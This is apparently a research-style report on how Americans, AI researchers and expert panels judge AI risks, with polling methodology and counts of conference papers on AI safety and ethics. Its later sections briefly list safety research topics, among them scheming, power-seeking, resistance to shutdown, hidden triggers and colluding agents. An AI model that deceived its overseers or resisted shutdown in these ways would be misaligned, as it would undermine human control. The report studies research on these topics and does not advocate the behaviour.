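*Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), by the polling firm Slingshot Strategies, describes a similar survey in which 1,087 adults spoke their answers into a microphone in March and April 2026. Their most common worries were weak regulation, job loss, and misinformation and deepfakes. The largest group, a third of the sample, had mixed feelings that included concern. Both surveys came before the warnings of September 2026, and people may mention extinction more often now.

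### Why a percentage is hard to read

When Rethink Priorities asked Americans in June 2023 for the chance of extinction, the most common answer was about 1% and the median was about 15%. Questions that ask for a probability, rather than whether something is "somewhat likely", can therefore be less exact than they seem.

An invented group of twenty people shows how both can be true. Five say 1%, one says 2%, two say 5%, two say 10%, two say 20%, and the other eight say 25%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 50%, 70%, 80% and 100%. The most common answer is 1%. The median is 15%, halfway between the tenth answer (10%) and the eleventh (20%). The mean is 26%, as in the real poll. Only five of the twenty gave the most common answer, while twelve put the chance at 10% or more.

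People may not mean these numbers literally. Someone who says 1% may mean "practically impossible" and might have said one in a million if that had come to mind. Changing all five 1% answers to one in a million leaves the median at 15%. Someone who says 50% may mean "no idea", and removing the two 50% answers lowers the median to 10%.

People's answers also depend on the time limit in the question. When YouGov set no limit, 44% of Americans said extinction from AI was very or somewhat likely. In Rethink Priorities' poll, 22% thought it at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within ten. The two organisations used different scales and samples, but Rethink Priorities asked the same people about both periods.

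Some questions are also conditional. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* asked how likely very advanced AI was to cause extinction or substantial disempowerment if humanity develops it. Someone who sees a 50% chance that such AI will ever exist and a 20% chance of disaster if it does should answer 20%, but their overall estimate of the risk is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. Respondents answered with a text box, a slider or buttons that showed ranges. A respondent can type 0.001% in a text box, but a range button groups that answer with everything else near zero.

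An average of such answers is therefore weak evidence of how likely the public thinks extinction is. It is more useful for comparing groups or tracking one group over time, when everyone answers the same question in the same format.

### Four polls on slowing AI

Within about two weeks in September 2026, four organisations asked Americans about slowing or stopping AI development. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports Politico's figures, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports those from Reuters and Ipsos.

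| Poll | What people could answer | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | Pause development or continue it | Pause 48%, continue 31%, don't know 22% | The Blaze |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | Several speeds, including a slower one and a complete stop | Most want to slow down, very few to stop | CBS News |
| Reuters/Ipsos, four days to 20 September, 1,277 adults | Slowing down would be a good thing or a bad thing | Good 55%, bad 13%, unsure or no answer 32% | The Straits Times |
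| Quinnipiac University, published 30 September | Four options, including stopping until safety can be evaluated and slowing down | Stop 30%, slow down 47%, others or no answer 23% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

This table could support a headline that nearly half of Americans want to halt AI development, that three in ten do, or that hardly anyone does. The results differ because respondents were offered different answers to choose from. Public opinion can't have changed that much in a fortnight.

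Politico's poll had no option for people who wanted AI development to slow down but not pause. They had to choose a pause, continued development, or "don't know". If Politico's respondents had the same opinions as Quinnipiac's, the 30% who wanted a stop would choose the pause, and another 18 points would have to come from the 47% who wanted to slow down to reach Politico's 48%. The remaining 29 points, plus the 23% who chose neither stopping nor slowing, make 52%, almost exactly Politico's combined total for "continue" and "don't know". The polls are therefore compatible, although this doesn't prove that respondents divided in this way.

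Quinnipiac and CBS News both offered a middle option, but Quinnipiac found 30% support for a stop and CBS News found very little. The most likely reason is that Quinnipiac's stop was temporary. A person who wants companies to wait until someone has evaluated the safety of their systems may well reject a complete stop and choose a slowdown instead.

Reuters and Ipsos asked whether a slowdown would be a good thing, and people can say yes to that without supporting any particular policy. Nearly a third of their respondents had no opinion, the highest share in any of these polls. Leaving those people out raises the share who call a slowdown good from 55% to 81%, and doing the same with Politico's poll raises support for a pause from 48% to 61%. Reports that omit the undecided can therefore make support look overwhelming in either poll.

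The alternatives offered can also change answers within a single poll. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution in AI, found in June 2026 that voters preferred a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. When the alternative was mandatory standards, 21% chose the ban. Most of the people who chose the ban over no regulation evidently wanted some rules, and the ban was the only option that offered any.

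### Wording, order and who pays

Agreement bias is people's tendency to say yes whatever the question is. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults by the advocacy group Demand Progress, includes two questions that invite it. One asked whether, in the next few years, AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous", with weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples; 63% said yes. The other asked whether AI companies should have to prove their systems are safe before release; 76% said yes.

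If one person in five said yes to anything, 20 of the 76 points would not reflect real agreement. The other 56 would come from the remaining 80% of people, of whom 70% would really agree. The same calculation reduces the 63% to 54%. Both would still be majorities, but the 54% would be a narrow one, and for a very modest claim. A pollster can measure this bias directly by asking half of the sample the opposite question.

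Small changes in wording often affect poll answers less than one might expect. In 2023, YouGov tested three versions of a question about pausing some AI research. One mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause. Support was between 58% and 61% in all three, even though one included a statement of opposition. Rethink Priorities wrote that "some" leaders had signed and that others disagreed, and found 51% in support and 25% against.

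How a survey defines AI may matter more. In January 2023, Monmouth University described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities left out that description, and 48% expected more good than harm. But Rethink Priorities also asked Monmouth's question about a federal agency to regulate AI, with very little change, and found 70% in favour, compared with Monmouth's 55%. Since these nearly identical questions produced results 15 points apart, differences in samples or dates must also account for some of the larger gap.

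Making a question more concrete can reverse the result. Slingshot Strategies found that people leaned against the general idea of using AI in warfare. When interviewers described AI processing targeting data in Iran, more people supported it than opposed it, and many distinguished between a machine that analyses data and one that makes decisions.

Question order has a similar effect. Someone who has just answered a question about human extinction has that danger in mind when answering the next one, about slowing AI down. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* warns that wording and order can influence results. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) deliberately briefs people before asking for their views. Its questionnaire describes the benefits of AI, then concerns such as criminals or hostile groups taking down energy grids. It labels some of these concerns as long-term or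 hypothetical. This method can show what people think after hearing about both sides but not what they thought before, so its results don't belong in the same series as those of one-line polls.

Advocacy groups with an obvious interest in the answers pay for many AI polls. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports on a 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible. In the question, being careful meant keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, a goal few people would oppose.

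But pollsters without such a sponsor got similar results when they offered the same kind of choice. In December 2025, 8 in 10 voters told Fox News that they favoured careful development over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In September 2026, 73% told Reuters and Ipsos that safe and responsible development mattered more than staying ahead, and 23% said the opposite. The lopsided result seems to come from asking people to choose between care and speed, regardless of who sponsors the poll.

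Polls commissioned by advocates do not always find more concern, either. The poll that Gold reported was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against, and half of the voters surveyed said that AI was moving too fast. AP-NORC, which had no such client, found 64% that month. TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* reported an Economist/YouGov poll that found 71% in May. Sponsors probably have more influence through which questions they ask and which answers they publicise than through how the answers are counted.

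### Humans or machines

When Quinnipiac asked people to choose which worried them more, 52% chose humans who use AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% had no opinion. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about harm by people. However, the question measured how many people put each danger first, not how much more it worried them than the other.

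Many people who chose humans were also concerned about AI itself. In the same poll, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Since 73% and the 52% who chose humans add up to 125%, at least 25% of adults must have given both answers. CBS News did not make people choose, and it also found that most worried about AI acting on its own to harm people, while even more worried about misuse. Because both question formats gave the same order, it is fairly safe to say that people worry more about misuse.

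The top answer to Quinnipiac's question may not be people's main worry overall. When Pew Research Center asked people why they saw high risks from AI, the most common reason was the loss of human skills and connections, which is neither misuse nor loss of control. Quinnipiac's question didn't cover that loss or jobs.

### What survives every wording

More Americans want AI development to slow down than to speed up, and this has been true since pollsters began asking. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute in which 72% wanted slower development and 8% wanted faster. Even when Politico's question offered no middle option between pausing AI development and continuing it, pausing led by 17 points. Even Trump voters leaned towards a pause, by 44% to 40%, according to The Blaze.

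Support for safety rules is broader, even when the question mentions a drawback. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 9% were against. In the February and March survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

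AP-NORC's September poll asked people to rate the importance of several goals for government on the same scale. About 8 in 10 called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. According to the Los Angeles Times, about half said this about promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. These differences help to rule out the possibility that people simply approve of anything that sounds sensible, because a habit of agreeing should raise all the ratings alike.

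## How do AI researchers' views differ from the public's?

AI researchers expect far more good from AI than the public does, but they worry about many of the same harms. They are less afraid of job losses and think human extinction is less likely, although in 2023 the median researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. They are more pessimistic than the public about smaller disasters and some kinds of bias and misuse.

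### Higher hopes, similar fears

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares how 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts answered the same questions between August and October 2024. To find the experts, Pew Research Center listed authors and speakers from 21 conferences and emailed the 7,933 whose addresses it could obtain. About 13% took part. The conferences included NeurIPS, one of the main ones in machine learning, FAccT, which is about fairness and accountability, and trade events such as the AI in Finance Summit in New York. The experts therefore include people who study AI's harms for a living and probably others who sell AI products. Pew weighted the public sample but not the expert sample, because there are no reliable figures on who works in AI.

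| View | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will harm them personally | 15% | 43% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
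| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |
| Worry more about too little regulation than too much | 56% | About 60% |
| Little or no confidence that companies will use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

AI experts and the public are 52 points apart on whether AI will benefit them personally, but within about five points of each other on inaccurate information, bias, control, regulation and trust in companies. So the experts' enthusiasm for the technology does not extend to the industry. Their trust in companies varies by employer, though, and 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence, compared with 39% of those at private firms.

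Uncertainty among the public explains little of the gap between their views and those of experts. A third of the public did not know whether AI would help or harm them, but among people who chose one or the other, 84% of experts and 36% of the public expected to benefit, a difference of 48 points.

Experts are more positive about AI than the public even when men and women are compared separately. Among men, 63% of experts expected AI to have a good effect on the country, compared with 22% of the public. Among women, the figures were 36% and 12%. Most of the experts were men, who tend to be more positive about AI, but this accounts for little of the gap. If half the experts had been women, the overall expert figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%, still far above the public's 17%.

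The experts are less worried than the public about job losses overall, but not for every occupation. About three-quarters of each group expected fewer cashiers. Sixty-two percent of experts expected job losses for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. The public was more likely than the experts to expect job losses for musicians, teachers and doctors.

A larger and more international survey shows a similar pattern. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive since 2020. They collected answers in June and July 2024 and kept 4,260, from researchers in at least 92 countries. They compared these with figures on the British public from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey.

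Only 9% of the researchers thought that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public. Less than 1% of researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, but 36% of the public held that view. When the two groups picked AI's possible harms from a list, however, they chose the same top three, namely disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. In fourth place the public put worse customer service, and the researchers put less social interaction. (In Pew's survey it was the public who worried more about losing human connection, so this particular difference may depend on the country or the wording.)

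The researchers were also fairly strict about their own field. Two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the effects. Only a quarter would let companies train models on any publicly available text or images. Among those with an opinion, just under half of both researchers and the British public wanted companies to get explicit permission from the people who made the material.

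These comparisons have two weaknesses. The researchers came from around the world, while the members of the public were all from Britain, although the UCL team found no substantial differences when it checked its British researchers separately. More importantly, the researchers in both surveys answered in 2024, before the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026 and before the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown. Researchers' views may have changed since.

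### How each group weighs risk against benefit

People can dislike a use of AI because they think it is dangerous, because they think it is useless, or because they give danger a lot of weight. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues tried to separate these reasons in *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024). They surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academics who work on AI, using 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as "teaches students" or "destroys humanity". Each person rated a random 15 statements for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value, meaning how positive or negative the development would be. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

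On average the public saw more risk than the experts did (35 compared with 19) and less benefit (−5 compared with 15). The team then ran a regression, which finds the weights that best predict people's overall rating from the risk and benefit they see. The results were:

Experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

An extra point of risk lowers the public's overall rating about half as much as an extra point of benefit raises it (0.361 ÷ 0.703 = 0.51), and lowers the experts' rating about a third as much (0.195 ÷ 0.623 = 0.31).

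| AI decides on medical treatments | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Risk they saw | 12.8 | 45.9 |
| Benefit they saw | 55.1 | 5.8 |
| Starting point in the formula | −10.1 | −3.6 |
| Effect of risk | −2.5 | −16.6 |
| Effect of benefit | +34.3 | +4.1 |
| Predicted value | +21.7 | −16.1 |
| Value they actually gave | +38.5 | −15.1 |

The prediction is close for the public and too low for the experts. The error for the experts isn't surprising, since the weights come from people's average ratings across many statements and may not fit any single statement.

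The different weights seem to matter much less than the ratings themselves, though Brauner and colleagues name both as sources of disagreement. Putting the public's ratings of medical decisions into the experts' formula gives −15.4, almost the same as the −16.1 from the public's own formula. Averaged over all 71 statements, the public's ratings give about −20 with either formula. The experts put less weight on risk but start from a lower baseline, and the two differences roughly cancel out. The public's lower opinion of AI therefore comes almost entirely from seeing it as more dangerous and less useful.

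The experts were more concerned than the public about some risks. They thought it more likely that criminals will misuse AI (91 compared with 68) and that AI will favour certain groups of people (67 compared with 13), and they rated both as riskier. The public thought it more likely that humans will lose control of AI (18 compared with −24 among the experts). Both groups doubted that AI will destroy humanity, but the experts doubted it much more strongly (−76 compared with −20).

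These figures for single statements are imprecise because only about 25 experts rated each statement. The team also recruited many of its experts through personal contacts, and fewer than half of the 119 described themselves as experts or recognised authorities. The rest called themselves well-informed or said they had basic knowledge.

A larger study by Bao and colleagues, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, grouped 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by the pattern of risks and benefits they saw.

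| Attitude profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Scientists were nearly five times as likely as the public to be positive, but twice as many scientists were ambivalent as positive, so calling them simply optimists would be misleading. Similarly, in the German data, people who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit, but this link was much weaker among experts (a correlation of −0.30) than among the public (−0.64). Researchers seem more willing than the public to see the same technology as both very useful and very dangerous.

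### The dispute over extinction probabilities

None of these studies asked researchers to give the chance of a catastrophe as a percentage. The best-known surveys that do are run by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 people who had published in any of six leading AI venues.

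AI researchers answering one survey question assumed that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, such as human extinction. The median probability for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%, and 38% of the researchers gave it at least a 10% chance. Still, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of them put the worst outcome at 5% or more.

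Each researcher also answered one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Of those asked about any route to that outcome, 47% gave it at least a 10% chance, compared with 51% of those asked only about the route through humans failing to control AI. The narrower outcome can't be more likely, because the broader one includes it. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it suggests that researchers weren't calculating very carefully.

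American adults gave higher odds that year, with a median of 15% for extinction by 2100 in the Rethink Priorities poll. The researchers' questions covered more than extinction, so the difference on extinction alone may be larger. Among the researchers, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. A later section tests this explanation.

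O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL argue that the survey should not have asked for such probabilities. They say the question treats AI researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They also argue that a single number hides how uncertain and divided the researchers are, and that the format excludes people who think about risk in other terms. They add that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

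Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers criticisms of this kind in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She agrees that the forecasts are unreliable and change with the wording, but says the answers disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. She also argues that governments can't avoid guessing, because any decision to rush or regulate a technology rests on some view of its dangers. Half of the respondents rated other dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

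Worried researchers may also have been more likely to reply. However, the invitation said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Only 10% said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines particularly interested them, and the median answer among people who had thought about it little or very little was also 5%. This is good evidence that AI safety enthusiasts did not produce the result, but the views of the 85% who never replied are unknown.

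The UCL survey is more exposed to this problem. It reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who opened the questionnaire. AI Impacts puts the UCL rate at 4%, counting only the answers that the UCL team analysed. Counting people who reached the end gives about 5% for the UCL survey and 14% for the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts paid participants $50, while UCL paid them nothing.

It is also unclear whether researchers who answer 5% mean one in twenty. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, some respondents first saw examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of other respondents. Grace replies that as far as she knows this effect has appeared only once, and that someone who thinks the chance is tiny would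 more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. Her second point is reasonable, but it would be unwise to take 5% literally until someone repeats the experiment with AI researchers. The survey of researchers is more convincing evidence that a large share of the field does not regard the danger as absurd.

Grace also concedes that the questions do not measure how much of the 5% refers to extinction. Some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind. It is therefore wrong to report that the typical AI researcher sees a 5% chance of human extinction.

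### Why so few name it first

The UCL team asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and received 3,718 answers. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. The team presents these results as a corrective to AI safety researchers' attention to long-term dangers.

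The figure depends on how the coders drew their categories. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) separately, although a researcher who worries that AI won't follow human wishes may well be thinking of a catastrophe. They also separated out superintelligent or sentient AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these four categories to the original figure gives 12.0%, or less if some answers fell into more than one category. But merging categories would raise the totals for other worries too. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. By either count, only a small minority named loss of control or extinction as their main worry.

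This is consistent with the AI Impacts survey, because naming a main worry and estimating a probability are different tasks. Suppose a researcher is almost certain that fake videos will damage the next election, and thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe later in the century. She could sincerely answer "misinformation" in the UCL survey and "5%" in the AI Impacts survey. Grace and colleagues found both patterns in one survey. When researchers rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserve, the spread of false information came first, with 86% saying it deserves substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals came seventh.

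A 5% chance that eight billion people die amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from fake videos. A researcher who takes her 5% literally and still names misinformation isn't ranking dangers by expected harm. She may think the catastrophe is distant, since the 2023 respondents gave even odds that machines would outdo humans at every task by 2047. She may have meant some outcome short of extinction, or she may have used 5% to mean "probably not, but who knows". The surveys don't show which explanation is most common.

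Researchers' main worries about AI also vary with their beliefs about its future. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually understood as AI that matches humans at most mental tasks) is inevitable. Of these researchers, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. But the researchers who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, so believing that very powerful AI is coming does not by itself make researchers cautious.

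### Newer surveys of experts

AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. The most recent figures come from smaller panels of selected experts, which are not samples of the whole field.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts made between 19 May and 10 June 2026 by a panel that included AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The panel estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI causes an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

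This reverses the usual pattern, in which the public is more pessimistic. One possible reason is that the public expects slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey the institute ran that spring, in which the median expert predicted that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success in 2030, while the median member of the public predicted 2037. People who think AI will stay weak for longer have less reason to expect it to cause a disaster. The experts put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

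The public thus seems to consider human extinction more likely than experts do, and a disaster on the scale of an air crash less likely. The two comparisons were made three years apart with different samples, so the pattern needs checking in a single survey. The pattern does fit the German finding that the public thought loss of control more likely than the experts did, and criminal misuse less likely.

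A panel of people who work on AI risk gave much more alarming estimates. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the views of 272 experts, including professors, policymakers, corporate risk managers and staff of government AI safety institutes. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures. Catastrophic could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of privacy or democratic norms.

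If 18 such risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 85%. They are not independent, so the panel's implied figure must be lower, but it is still hard to reconcile with the other panel's forecasts. Experts on that other panel gave a one-in-four chance that a major harm event, if one happens by 2050, happens by 2031. This implies roughly a 15% chance of such an event by 2031. The two panels used different definitions, and the MIT one includes harms that are difficult to measure. Still, people who have chosen to work on AI risk presumably rate it higher than the average researcher does. A news report that "experts" foresee catastrophe may refer to either kind of panel.

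### What experts disagree about

Individual researchers' estimates of the risk vary widely around these averages, with some near zero and others above 50%. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of such differences in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show that has hosted many prominent AI researchers. They used language models to break each guest's argument into five types of premise: current facts, forecasts, beliefs about cause and effect, definitions, and values. The models then compared optimists' arguments with pessimists' and marked where they were incompatible.

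On existential risk, 40% of the root disagreements (those that would remain if the others were settled) were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about values. Facts were the most common type of premise, at 39%, so the guests talked about facts often but disagreed about them relatively seldom.

Computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks that superintelligence will emerge gradually and that people will develop countermeasures along the way, including AI systems that protect users from other AI systems. Roman Yampolskiy, also a computer scientist, thinks that no one can guarantee permanent control over a system that keeps changing itself, and that people would get no second chance after a failure. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether humanity could recover from a mistake.

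Arguments about jobs had a similar structure, but nearly half of the root disagreements were about forecasts, mainly whether new jobs will replace lost ones as they did after earlier inventions. In arguments about AI companions, speakers also disagreed about what counts as a real relationship and how much it is worth, but the sample was too small to establish that values and definitions played an unusually large part.

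Podcast guests are not a cross-section of AI researchers, and some in the study, such as the investor Ray Dalio, are not researchers. The language models also had to infer many values that speakers left unstated. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither had reservations about 196 of them, but they did not check how the models classified the guests' disagreements. Koçak and colleagues cite a very different study that supports the main result. Opposing experts in that study discussed AI risk for months but hardly moved closer to agreement, and they too disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts.

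## Which risks do academic conferences write about?

Computer science researchers publish much of their best work at annual conferences, where reviewers select papers much as they would for a journal. Most papers at the leading AI conferences are not about risk. Among those that are, the most common subjects are biased decisions, privacy, and the inner workings and weaknesses of AI models. Very few papers are about jobs, and few are mainly about keeping AI under human control.

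### Safety papers have overtaken ethics papers

For *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) collected 69,344 papers that ten conferences accepted for their main programmes between 2020 and 2025, and analysed the 69,290 that had a usable abstract. They call the seven general conferences on machine learning or language processing, such as NeurIPS, the mainstream venues. The other three, including FAccT, are much smaller and specialise in ethics and society.

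Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Their number grew 38-fold, but their share grew about 13-fold because the conferences nearly tripled in size. Most of the rise came after 2023, when there were 160 safety papers. Ethics papers stayed at around 5% to 7% of the total. Safety papers overtook them in 2025, when there were 1,213 ethics papers, and together the two made up about one in eight accepted papers.

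Safety papers were about as common at the three ethics venues as at mainstream ones, and in 2025 they made up about 6% of the programme at both. Silva and Oduro conclude that safety research barely enters the ethics venues, reporting that 97.1% of safety papers appeared at mainstream venues and only 63 at the ethics venues. But the mainstream venues accepted 97.5% of all the papers, so their share of safety papers is almost exactly proportional. About a third of ethics papers, by contrast, appeared at the three small ethics venues, where they filled most of the programme.

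### What counts as a safety paper

Silva and Oduro used a language model to classify each paper as ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning, based on its title and abstract. They instructed the model to choose ethics or safety when the class was unclear. A second pass removed papers in which the ethical or safety concern was only a side note, leaving 6,408 papers, 9.2% of the total.

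As a check, a model from a different company repeated both steps on a sample of papers. The two models' decisions matched for 98% of papers on whether to keep them in the first step, and for 85% on whether the concern was central enough in the second. Where the second-step decisions differed, a human reader agreed with the original model in 29 of 34 cases. Errors of this size make the exact counts uncertain, but they are very unlikely to explain a 38-fold rise.

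The definition of safety matters more. It covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, and most of these papers need not mention extinction. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 761 are about interpretability, which means working out what goes on inside a model. The next largest topics are red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses (422), and alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as people want (398). A study of how a small model adds two numbers could count as interpretability, and therefore as safety. The abstracts of 37% of the safety papers describe no harm of any kind.

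The definition also makes the number of safety papers depend on the growth of language models. Silva and Oduro classify a paper about fooling an image classifier as reliability research, but one about fooling a chatbot as safety research. A research group that switched from image classifiers to chatbots after ChatGPT came out would have added to the rise in safety papers without becoming any more worried. Such switches probably explain some of the increase. Research on attacking, testing and restricting models grew from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025.

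Roytburg and Miller, whose study is discussed below, used a broader definition of safety that includes most research on making AI reliable. Silva and Oduro compared the two classifications on papers that appear in both datasets. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety, Silva and Oduro classified only 27% that way and put most of the others under reliability or general machine learning. The two classifications agreed on ethics about 81% of the time. Estimates of how much safety research exists therefore depend heavily on who classifies the papers.

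Few papers are mainly about the disasters that feature in public arguments for AI safety. Silva and Oduro found 28 in six years, with 14 on scheming (AI that hides its real aims from people), 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities, 2 on controlling AI systems that people can't trust, and 1 on biological risks. This is a minimum because each paper counts toward only one main topic, so a paper that tries to get instructions for a biological weapon out of a chatbot would probably count as red-teaming rather than biological risks. The count also leaves out workshops and preprints (papers that researchers post online without waiting for peer review), where much of the newest safety research appears.

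Silva and Oduro also report that only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. But their coding rules excluded catastrophic risk and general references to "harmful content", so a paper about preventing human extinction could count as mentioning no harm to people.

### What each field studies

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) looked at the topics in more detail. Its 1,775 ethics papers come from the two largest ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, and go back to 2018. Safety has no equivalent conference, so the study's 1,780 safety papers come from peer-reviewed work and the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers, some of them at AI companies. One of the two authors read the titles and abstracts and gave each paper up to three labels from a long list of risks.

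Among ethics risks, biased automated decisions were by far the most common, with 843 labels. A lack of good ways to measure fairness came next (319), and gaps in legal liability and accountability had 161. Among safety risks, poor choices in designing a model were the most common (282). Other safety labels included robots and other machines that act in the physical world (154) and systems that learn the wrong goal (145), so much of the safety research is about ordinary engineering failures. Papers also covered more alarming possibilities, though less often, including AI that seeks power or resources as a means to other goals (120), AI that improves itself (37) and AI that resists being shut down (34).

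Some subjects belong almost entirely to one field. Ethics papers deal with racial disparities, facial recognition, software that manages workers, and automated decisions that people have no way to challenge. Safety papers deal with hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, AI agents that collude, and models whose written reasoning does not match how they reached an answer.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers both study opaque models, unreliable benchmarks (standard tests of what AI can do), poor information about training data, weak governance and malicious use, but often in different ways. With opaque models, for example, an ethics researcher might ask whether a rejected loan applicant gets an explanation she can act on, while a safety researcher might examine the model's internal workings to monitor or control it.

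Ethics papers at the big technical conferences also cover a narrower range of topics. Silva and Oduro found that almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML, another large machine learning conference, were about privacy. At FAccT and AIES, many more were about governance, accountability and the involvement of affected people.

### How the topics compare with the public's worries

In its 2024 survey, Pew Research Center asked American adults and AI experts about several harms in the same way, so the results are useful to compare with Silva and Oduro's counts.

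| Worry | US adults highly concerned | AI experts highly concerned | Papers with a related main topic, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate information | 66% | 70% | 187 on misinformation and public discourse |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% | No such category |
| Job loss | 56% | 25% | 58 on labour and data work |
| Biased decisions | 55% | 55% | 1,778 on fairness and discrimination |

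The public is about equally concerned about job loss and biased decisions, but there are roughly 30 times as many papers about bias. Even the figure of 58 for job loss is too high, because that category also covers the conditions of people who label data for AI companies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh applied their label for job displacement, unemployment and wage polarisation only 15 times.

Academic conferences also give little attention to the loss of human skills and relationships, the reason Americans gave most often for rating AI's risks as high. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted 17 labels for emotional dependence on AI, 9 for the loss of skills and 6 for declining trust between people.

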